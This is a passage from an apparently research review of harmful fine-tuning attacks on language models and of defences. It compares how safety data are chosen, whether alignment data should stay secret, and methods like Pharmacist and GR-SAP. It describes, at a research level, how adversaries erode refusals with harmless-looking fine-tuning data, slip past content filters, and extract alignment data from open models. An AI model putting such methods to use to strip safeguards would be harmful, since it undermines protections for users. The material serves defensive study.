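The team trained for three epochs in every case, so a larger safety set also produced more updates on refusals and made up a larger share of the training mixture. Repeating the 5,000 Low-Sim examples until they made up the same share as a larger set would show whether the benefit comes from new examples or from more training on refusals.

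The benefit of more data shows no sign yet of levelling off. For both Llama models and Gemma-2-2B, going from 1,000 random examples to 5,000 lowered the harmfulness score after fine-tuning by about 6 points on average, and going to the full pool lowered it by another 6. Gemma-2-9B doesn't fit this pattern, mainly because of its odd results on openly harmful data.

### Where the advice to diversify comes from

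The published paper doesn't recommend varied safety data, although the overlap hypothesis seems to imply that safety data should be varied. It advises keeping alignment data confidential and choosing models whose alignment data are unlike the customer's task. It comes closest to recommending variety when it explains its results, stating that a guardrail formed on a narrow range of examples is more likely to collapse.

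Researchers have been selecting data for diversity for longer when the goal is to improve a model's answers in general. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier methods that select data for quality, complexity and diversity, but say these methods don't explicitly consider safety. They knew of only one earlier method for selecting alignment data with safety in mind, the similarity method of Hsiung and colleagues.

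The reasoning behind the advice is that varied refusals point in many directions in representation space, so no single task can be close to all of them. Examples that are all close to one task must also resemble one another. If c_A is the average cosine between all pairs of safety examples, including each example paired with itself, then the set's average similarity to any task is at most the square root of c_A. A varied set with c_A = 0.09 could not exceed 0.3 for any task, including tasks the developer did not anticipate. This is an advantage over a Low-Sim subset, which is dissimilar only to the task it was built for and may be close to another.

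However, the limit applies only to average similarity. A varied set will usually contain some examples very close to any given task, and the refusals they teach could still fail if overlap erodes refusals individually. A developer who knows the task can also choose a subset with a lower average similarity to it than a set meant for every task.

Hsiung and colleagues did not measure diversity, although they could have computed c_A with little extra work from the vectors they had already stored. Their results therefore don't directly support the advice to diversify.

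A single number might not capture the diversity of safety data, because examples can vary in the kinds of harm they cover, how they phrase requests and how they word refusals. The BeaverTails prompts cover many subjects, but one model wrote all the replies that the team used. Adding new subjects to such a dataset would test a different kind of diversity than adding new styles of refusal.

### Choosing examples by simulating an attack

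*Pharmacist* selects safety examples by estimating how well they prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning. A selector gives each example a weight, and it adjusts the weights by repeating four steps:

1. Train the model for one step on a batch of safety examples, counting each example in proportion to its weight.
2. Move the model's weights a short distance in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would take them.
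3. Measure the model's error on safe answers to a separate set of harmful prompts.
4. Raise the weights of the safety examples that reduce this error and lower the others.

The highest-ranked examples become the new alignment set. In symbols, if w is the list of example weights and θ(w) is the model after the first step, the selector minimises

$$f\big(\theta(w)-\alpha\,\nabla h(\theta(w))\big)$$

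Here h is the error on harmful answers, f is the error on safe answers, and α sets the size of the simulated attack. The separate set contains 200 prompts, each with one harmful and one safe answer. The selector doesn't need any of the customer's data, which Liu and colleagues see as its main advantage over selection by similarity.

The team aligned three base models on 5,000 examples chosen from 11,604 BeaverTails examples. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 900 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 harmful examples. A classifier judged the models' answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts, and the table gives the percentage it judged unsafe.

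| Alignment data | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,604 examples | 62.5 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| 5,000 random examples | 65.1 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| 5,000 chosen by Pharmacist | 61.3 | 61.0 | 57.6 |
| 5,000 least similar to the task | 78.2 | 77.2 | 75.1 |

Models aligned on examples selected by Pharmacist were 2.7 to 4.0 points safer than models aligned on randomly selected ones, but for two of the three models, using all the data was safer still. The stronger argument for the selection is that it saves time. Aligning Llama took 1.3 hours with the selected examples and about 3 hours with the full set, although selecting the examples took 3.9 hours the first time.

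Even the small advantage over random selection is uncertain. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two scores near 65% has a standard error of about 2 points if the scores are independent. The team also tried five other values of α with Llama, and the scores averaged 65.2%, nearly the same as the score for random examples. The value they adopted gave the best result of the six, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

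Using all 11,604 examples rather than a random 5,000 lowered harmfulness by 4.5 points on average across the three models, an effect about as large as in the earlier experiment. Each alignment run lasted 20 epochs regardless of set size, so the larger set again meant more training.

The content of the safety examples mattered far more. Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with RepNoise-Refusal, a safety dataset of only 5,018 examples. After fine-tuning on mathematics with no harmful examples mixed in, the model aligned on this smaller set gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the prompts, compared with 57.5% for the model aligned on all the BeaverTails data. This is probably because RepNoise-Refusal, as its name suggests, contains clear refusals, while some BeaverTails answers may be harmless without refusing anything. The paper's tables don't give scores from before fine-tuning, so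 the BeaverTails model may already have given many unsafe answers by then.

### The least-similar rule in a different pool

The last row of the table is evidence against choosing safety data by dissimilarity alone. It uses the selection rule of Hsiung and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues call TaskVary. All three base models were 13 to 14 points less safe with the least similar examples than with a random selection of the same size. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on other tasks, the gap was 7.8 points for news classification and 10.0 points for film reviews. It grew to 16.3 points when the mathematics data contained no harmful examples. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test prompts alone.

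Selecting the least similar examples worked better with RepNoise-Refusal, but still brought no clear benefit over random selection. Liu and colleagues selected 2,500 examples and varied the share of harmful data from none to 30%. Average harmfulness was 29.3% with the least similar examples and 29.5% with random ones. They conclude that dissimilarity alone is not enough for selecting examples from complex datasets.

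This experiment contradicts the claim that Low-Sim data are generally better than random data, at least in this pool. It was not a replication of the original experiment, because it included no High-Sim models. The most similar examples might have done even worse.

The quality of the answers could explain the conflict. Hsiung and colleagues used answers from one safety-trained model, so nearly every example in their pool should be a usable refusal. In a more mixed pool, vague or unhelpful answers might be more common among the examples least like a mathematics problem. Selecting the most distant examples would then also select lower-quality answers.

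The two teams also seem to have measured similarity differently. Liu and colleagues' similarity selection took 20 seconds and used 0.73 GB of GPU memory. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 GB at the usual precision, so they probably used a much smaller text encoder instead of the chat model's hidden states. Such an encoder could rank the examples quite differently. Repeating the selection on the same BeaverTails pool with Llama's hidden states would show whether the measure or the pool was responsible for the difference in results.

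### Giving fragile refusals more training

A developer can also keep all the safety examples and change how much training each kind receives. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that fine-tuning makes a model forget some refusals much sooner than others. They note that the refusals forgotten sooner often belong to kinds of example that are rare in the alignment data.

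To find vulnerable alignment examples, the team fine-tuned an aligned Llama model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data added. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly tested the model on the prompts from its alignment data. They labelled an example "vulnerable" if the model ever gave a harmful answer to a prompt it had answered safely before.

The actual alignment training then draws more often from whichever group, vulnerable or not, the model currently handles worse. For each group i, the training objective combines the ordinary error ℓ_i with the error after a small, deliberately damaging change ε_i to the model's weights:

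$$f_i(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$$

The value of λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the refusals and then learns to keep them when its weights change.

The team aligned the model on 2,000 examples and fine-tuned it on SST2, the dataset of labelled film-review sentences, again with 10% harmful data.

| Alignment method | Unsafe answers |
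|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.9% |
| Full method | 20.0% |
| Full method without the two groups | 26.4% |
| Only the vulnerable group | 29.3% |
| Only the other group | 34.0% |

About half of the improvement remained without the groups, so resistance to weight changes seems to matter as much as balance between the groups. In the last two rows, which are more relevant to data selection, training on either group alone left the model less safe than training on both. Similarly, discarding the most similar refusals usually hurt Hsiung and colleagues' models on ordinary tasks. The method also lowered unsafe answers from 23.1% to 12.4% when the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful.

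These results suggest that models forget some refusals easily whatever the fine-tuning task. The team labelled the examples using a Llama model and Alpaca, yet the same labels helped on three tasks with checkable answers, on a separate set of general instructions and on a Qwen model. The refusals that the model forgot also overlapped substantially between film reviews, mathematics and news. If forgetting depended on a refusal's similarity to the task, the model should have forgotten different refusals after training on such different tasks.

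However, all three datasets in that comparison contained 10% harmful examples, which could have erased the same refusals each time, whatever the other 90% contained. Repeating the comparison with only harmless data would test the overlap hypothesis better. Another test could use the vulnerable examples. The team identified them by fine-tuning on Alpaca, so if the hypothesis is right, their vectors should be closer to Alpaca than those of the other refusals.

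Neither this study nor *Pharmacist* measures the effect of making the safety data more varied while keeping everything else the same. The vulnerability results come closest, because they show a benefit from extra training on refusals that the original data cover poorly.

### Safety examples that imitate the task

Some researchers recommend safety data that resemble the fine-tuning data. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2025) study fine-tuning on tasks with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions. They show that an attacker can subtly restructure almost any such dataset so that training on it makes a model far more dangerous. The altered data still look harmless, and the model still does reasonably well at the task.

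Their remedy is to mix in safety examples that imitate the format and prompting style of the customer's fine-tuning data. If the task consists of multiple-choice questions, a matching safety example might present a harmful question in the same layout and pair it with a refusal. They report that this restores safety significantly more effectively and efficiently than existing methods, with similar performance on the task. In their setting, then, it helps if the safety data resembles the task data.

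An earlier finding by Xiao and colleagues helps explain why. Models trained on lists became more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists. Safety examples in the same format would counter that association by showing the model that it shouldn't always answer requests in that format.

This is consistent with the overlap hypothesis because the two studies add safety examples at different stages of training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, classify defences by the stage at which they act. Hsiung and colleagues change the data at the alignment stage, which happens once, usually before the provider knows what customers will upload. The customer's fine-tuning data then contains nothing to reinforce the refusals learned during alignment. Eiras and colleagues add safety examples to the fine-tuning data itself, so training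 continues to correct the model whenever it starts to comply with harmful requests.

### How timing can reverse the effect

In a model with two weights, the same kind of safety example can be a poor choice for alignment but useful when mixed into fine-tuning data. Each input has two features. The first is 1 if the input is in the task's format, and the second is 1 if the request is harmful. An ordinary task example is (1, 0), a harmful request outside the task's format is (0, 1), and a harmful request in the task's format is (1, 1). As in the earlier linear example, the output is the dot product of the input and the weights, and a negative output is a refusal.

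Suppose alignment starts from weights of zero and trains the model to output −1 on one kind of harmful request. Fine-tuning then trains it to output +1 on the task, with or without safety examples mixed in.

| Alignment example | Mixed-in safety example | Final weights | Plain harmful request | Harmful request in task format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Task-like | None | (1, −0.5) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
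| Plain | Plain | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Plain | Task-like | (1, −2) | −2 | −1 |

Before fine-tuning, both aligned models output −1 on the harmful request in task format. After fine-tuning without mixed-in examples, the model aligned on the task-like example answers that request, while the other model neither answers nor refuses. Overlap causes this difference because the first model learned to refuse partly by putting a negative weight on the task's format, and fine-tuning reverses that weight.

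Mixing in safety examples that use the fine-tuning task's format strengthens the model's refusal of both task-formatted and plain harmful requests. Fine-tuning has weakened refusal of task-formatted requests, so the model makes errors on these examples, and correcting them forces it to rely on a request's harmfulness instead of its format. Plain safety examples change nothing, because the model still refuses plain harmful requests and makes no error to learn from.

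In real models, fine-tuning can weaken plain refusals too, since mixing in ordinary safety examples clearly helped in the experiments of Hsiung and colleagues. The two studies also define similarity differently. Eiras and colleagues imitate the layout and style of the task, whereas Hsiung and colleagues compare hidden states at the end of the answer. A refusal written in a multiple-choice format might still end like any other refusal and so have low similarity to the task by the second measure.

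To test this directly, researchers could align one model on High-Sim examples and another on Low-Sim examples, then fine-tune copies of each on the same task, mixing in plain safety examples, task-like ones or none. If timing explains the reversal, the Low-Sim model should be safer when nothing is mixed in, and task-like examples should protect both models better than the same number of plain ones. In the two-weight model, mixing in the task-like example leads to the same final weights whichever example the model was aligned on. If real models behave similarly, the choice of alignment data would matter less once the provider mixes in task-like safety examples.

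## Similarity checks and private alignment data

Based on their experiments, Hsiung and colleagues recommend that companies offering fine-tuning compare each customer's data with the alignment data of several models and choose the model whose alignment data is least similar. They also recommend that developers keep their alignment data confidential. These recommendations can conflict, because a provider that fine-tunes other developers' models needs those developers' alignment data to make the comparison.

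### Choosing a model by similarity

The proposed check has three steps:

1. The provider computes vectors for the customer's data and for the alignment data behind each candidate model.
2. It calculates the average cosine between the customer's data and each alignment set.
3. It fine-tunes the candidate with the lowest average.

The paper illustrates this with a diagram of five unnamed models but reports no test of it.

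The main experiment comes closest to testing this check. A provider using the check to choose among the High-Sim, Random and Low-Sim versions of a base model would pick Low-Sim, which was the safest in 34 of the 36 comparisons without defences and tied for safest in another. But the team made these versions differ in similarity as much as the pool of refusals allowed, and kept the base model, the instruction data and the number of safety examples the same. A provider's real candidates would probably differ in all three, and their alignment data might be almost equally similar to a given task.

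The check can select the less safe model when the candidates have different amounts of safety data. The Low-Sim subset of 5,000 leaves out the 2,774 refusals closest to the task, so the full pool must have a higher average similarity. The check would therefore select the Low-Sim model over the one aligned on the full pool. On Alpaca and SAMSum, the Low-Sim model was the less safe of the two in eight of ten comparisons.

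Differences between base models are even larger. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the models aligned on 5,000 random refusals gave unsafe answers to between 36.67% (Llama-2-7B) and 79.67% (Gemma-2-2B) of the test prompts. Nobody has shown that similarity scores predict such differences.

A provider could instead fine-tune a copy of each candidate model on the customer's data and test it on harmful prompts. This takes more compute than calculating cosine similarities, but it measures safety loss directly and doesn't require alignment data. The similarity check might still help shorten a long list of candidates first.

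### Comparing scores from different models

Raw cosine similarities from different models are not on the same scale. Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-0.6B gave quite different ranges for the same pool of refusals and the same four tasks, so the ranges reflect the models more than the data. If a provider ranked candidates by raw cosine similarity, the ranking would partly reflect differences in how the models represent text.

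One solution is a common encoder, a single model that computes the vectors for every alignment set and the customer's data. Some evidence suggests that scores from one small model can be useful for others. Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 using gradients from Qwen3-0.6B, then trained larger models on the remaining examples. Filtering reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. However, those scores compare gradients, and they rank training examples rather than candidate models. A common encoder also can't reflect how each candidate represents the texts, which matters if shared internal features cause the damage.

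The other solution is to calibrate each model's scores. The provider would measure the similarity between a model's alignment data and a range of reference tasks, then express the customer's score relative to those results:

$$z = \frac{S_{\text{customer}} - \text{mean}(S_{\text{reference}})}{\text{standard deviation}(S_{\text{reference}})}$$

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to customer's data | Mean for reference tasks | Standard deviation | Calibrated score |
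|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +2 |

Raw cosine similarity favours Model B, but the customer's data are unusually close to B's alignment data relative to B's reference mean, so calibration favours Model A. However, calibration also removes real differences between models. If a model's alignment data were close to ordinary tasks in general, its reference mean would be high, and the calibrated score would hide this closeness.

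### Checking without seeing the examples

A provider would not need to see a developer's refusals to calculate their average similarity to a task. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine over all pairs of alignment examples a and task examples t is the product of two means:

$$S(A,T)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_i\cdot t_j=\bar a\cdot\bar t$$

The developer could therefore supply the vector ā, which for Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and keep the examples private. This would make the two recommendations easier to combine.

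But anyone who had that vector could also use it to find which ordinary data lie closest to the refusals, which is the information that confidentiality is supposed to protect. Reporting exact scores to customers would reveal some of it too. A provider that takes the privacy argument seriously would have to keep the vectors and scores private, as well as the text.

### The privacy argument

Hsiung and colleagues warn that if alignment data become public, an adversary could write fine-tuning data that imitate them and so break down the guardrail. The argument has three premises:

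1. Greater overlap between fine-tuning data and alignment data weakens the guardrail.
2. Knowing the alignment data lets an adversary increase the overlap.
3. Keeping the data secret prevents this.

No experiment in the paper compares public with private alignment data, so the argument rests on how well each premise holds up.

The claim that similarity between alignment and fine-tuning data causes safety loss has some support, but the effect is modest. The average safety gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim models was 5.8 percentage points, and only about 3 points for the two base models whose High-Sim and Low-Sim versions were almost equally safe before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues deny that similarity explains safety loss at all. The experiments also varied the alignment data rather than the fine-tuning data, which is what an adversary would change.

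Anyone with the alignment data could almost certainly rank a large collection of ordinary examples by their similarity to it. It is less clear that this would help an adversary much more than other methods would. After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, even the Low-Sim models gave unsafe answers to between 49% and 85% of the test prompts. Similarity made almost no difference in Llama-2-7B. In the other base models, the High-Sim versions were less safe by 6.6 points on average, a small addition to already severe damage.

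The argument for keeping alignment data private is stronger when the fine-tuning data look harmless. A provider can screen uploads for openly harmful content, but content filters are poor at finding ordinary-looking examples that reduce safety. Reddy and colleagues had a language model rate every example in Tulu 3 for safety and removed the worst-rated fifth. The Qwen model had an attack success rate of 47.3% after training on the rest, compared with 47.7% after training on the unfiltered data. An adversary would therefore have a reason to use harmless-looking examples to evade screening, and knowing the alignment data might help the adversary choose them.

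Other research suggests, however, that an adversary doesn't need to know the alignment data. He and colleagues used none to find harmless examples that damage safety, and neither did Hsiung and colleagues in their clustering test. Careful selection may also be unnecessary, since in *When Safety Routing Breaks* even the examples chosen to conflict least with safety caused severe losses. Nobody has measured how much more damage an adversary could do with access to the alignment data.

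### Whether alignment data can stay secret

The third premise is that outsiders can't work out what secret alignment data look like. They may not need the exact examples, because overlap depends on similar representations rather than identical text. Anyone who uses a chat model can see how it refuses. Some developers draw on the same public safety datasets, so parts of a secret set may already be public.

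Outsiders can also recover training data from a model whose weights are public, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Their term "alignment data" includes examples that teach mathematics or reasoning as well as safety. They generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B, whose training data are public, and searched its roughly 939,000 instruction-training examples for the closest match to each text. Many of the texts had nearly the same meaning as a real example but different wording or numbers. The team conservatively estimated that a search for near-exact copies would have missed at least nine in ten of these matches.

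The recovered data were good enough to train another model. Barbero and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated examples and compared it with a version trained on the originals. The two scored similarly on most of eight benchmarks, but the model trained on generated examples scored 50% on following precise instructions, compared with 66% for the other. Some generated examples matched the originals much more closely than others. These figures are for the whole instruction set, and the recovery rate for refusals alone could be higher or lower.

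The method doesn't apply directly to closed models because it requires control over the format of the model's input, which closed services normally don't give users. Barbero and colleagues leave open how serious the risk is for such models. Closed models can also leak training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning led ChatGPT to reproduce parts of newspaper articles from its earlier training.

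### A model's own outputs as substitute safety data

Recovering safety data can also help to protect a model. Providers often want to mix the original alignment data into a customer's fine-tuning data, but few developers release them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the aligned model generate a substitute. The method has four stages:

1. The model writes requests of the kind it would refuse, covering 38 subjects such as cybercrime and self-harm, and then answers them.
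2. Filters remove requests that are garbled, trivial, repetitive or off the subject.
3. A safety classifier, WildGuard, checks the answers. The model rewrites any unsafe answer as a refusal.
4. The provider mixes the results into the customer's data, where they make up 10% of the examples.

Generating and cleaning the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the provider can reuse them for other customers.

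The team tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice datasets, and repeated each run three times. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that WildGuard classified as unsafe, averaged over four safety benchmarks. The figures below the first row are also averaged over the five tasks.

| Safety data mixed into fine-tuning | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
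|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |
| Original alignment data | 0.60 | not public | not public | not public |
| Aegis, a public safety dataset | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails, with its own answers | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |

With GR-SAP, all four models were safer after fine-tuning than before. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, though Mistral lost about 9 points on a pronoun test, where its results varied widely between runs. More safety data did not always help. When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's unsafe answers on one benchmark rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on school mathematics.

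Fang and colleagues call the generated data a reliable proxy for the original alignment data. To support this, they split the difference between the two datasets into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(C_s\,\|\,\hat C)=D_{KL}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[D_{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x))\big]$$

C_s is the original safety data and Ĉ is the generated data. The first term on the right is the difference between the original requests D_s and the generated requests D̂. The second is the average difference between the original answers μ_s and the model's answers P_θ to the same requests. The team argues that both terms are small, so Chen and colleagues' bound on safety loss should also be low.

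The evidence that the generated requests differ little from the originals is weak. It comes only from OLMo 2 and uses MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. The generated requests scored 0.455 against the originals, compared with an average of 0.293 for three public safety datasets. The generated answers scored 0.646, compared with an average of 0.244. The generated data are closer to the originals than the public datasets are, but a score of 0.455 hardly shows that the requests differ little.

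Resemblance to the original data also can't explain most of the benefit for Llama 3. When the team mixed in its generated data without any cleaning, the share of unsafe responses was 5.91%, only slightly below the 6.28% with no safety data. Removing the unsafe answers from the generated data lowered the share to 4.99%, and rewriting them as refusals lowered it to 0.58%. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously answered. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the team used WildGuard both to select the answers to rewrite and to evaluate the final models.

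A provider without access to a model's alignment data could still use the method to generate a substitute and compare it with the customer's data. OLMo 2 would be a good test case because researchers could check whether the generated and original data rank a set of tasks in the same order. If they did, providers would mostly no longer need the original data to run similarity checks on open models, but keeping that data secret would also protect those models much less than it is supposed to.

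### Closed services and open weights

The value of secrecy depends on who controls the fine-tuning.

| | Closed fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training | The provider | The user |
| Screening for harmful data | Possible | Up to the user |
| Mixing in safety examples | The provider can require it | Up to the user |
| Secrecy of alignment data | Feasible, though not absolute | Hard to maintain |
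| Similarity check | Easy for a developer that hosts its own models | Needs published or substitute alignment data |

Keeping alignment data private does little to stop a determined adversary when a model's weights are open, because the adversary can fine-tune the model on explicitly harmful data. The secrecy mainly hurts honest users who want to preserve the guardrail, because they cannot mix the original safety examples into their fine-tuning data.

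A closed service has a better case for keeping its alignment data private, since its users can't train on whatever they like and harmless-looking data may be the easiest way past its filters. But such a service also has stronger protections, which secrecy could at best supplement. It can add safety examples to every customer's data, including ones that imitate the customer's task, and test each fine-tuned model before releasing it. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, adding safety examples during fine-tuning usually lowered harmfulness far more than choosing the least similar alignment data did.

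### What published alignment data make possible

Some developers publish their alignment data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the Allen Institute for AI released the full training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo 3 models, as it had for OLMo 2. The institute's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the models' results on a range of safety tests. One of the published datasets, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, consists of pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), about 26,700 of the pairs, roughly a tenth of the total, concern safety. These come mainly from the public collections CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

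Outsiders can audit data like these. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used the OLMo releases to trace unwanted behaviour to particular stages and examples of training. In OLMo 3 7B, training on pairs of answers, a stage meant to improve the model, raised compliance with harmful role-play requests from 39.3% to 70.0%. Researchers could look for the cause because the data were public. Reddy and colleagues, another outside team, released their filtered version of Tulu 3 with a tool that lets other developers decide how much to remove. Among the examples they removed, they noticed many failed attempts to run code and many arithmetic word problems, but they present these patterns only as suggestions for further study.

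Public data also let researchers find and investigate possible flaws in safety tests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful prompts, used WildGuardMix for training and WildJailbreak for testing. In response to a reviewer, the paper acknowledges that the two datasets share a source, so familiarity with the style of the prompts might have inflated its scores. In a retest on 412 prompts unlike the training data, performance was only modestly lower.

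To study overlap, Hsiung and colleagues built their own aligned models. Researchers don't have to do this if they use a fully open model. They can measure how close a fine-tuning task is to the refusals the model was actually trained on, then measure how much safety the model loses after fine-tuning.

Developers can reuse published safety data in their own training too. For OLMo 2, mixing the original alignment data into the fine-tuning data kept unsafe answers at 0.60%, the same as before fine-tuning. Published data are also easier to edit. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) started from a public Dolci instruction set, removed the examples taken from WildGuardMix and every answer that opened with a refusal, and then added its own multilingual safety data.

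However, public safety datasets can make a model less safe. In the *GR-SAP* experiment, mixing BeaverTails answers into the fine-tuning data made three of the four models much less safe, even though the team had first removed the answers labelled unsafe. Developers would benefit more from the data used to align their particular model, or from a public dataset already tested on that model.

Some protections need no alignment data at all, which slightly weakens the case for making that data public. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after alignment and treats the difference as the direction of safety. After fine-tuning with LoRA, it corrects weight updates that deviate too far from that direction. *DataShield* screens the customer's data and also picks out low-risk examples that help maintain safety.

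Developers can also withhold only the unsafe answers in their preference data and release the refusals for audits, replication and later fine-tuning. Preference data may pair a refusal with an unsafe answer to the same request, as some of the training data in *How I Aligned Your Model* does. The unsafe answers are a more obvious hazard than the refusals because anyone could fine-tune a model on them directly.
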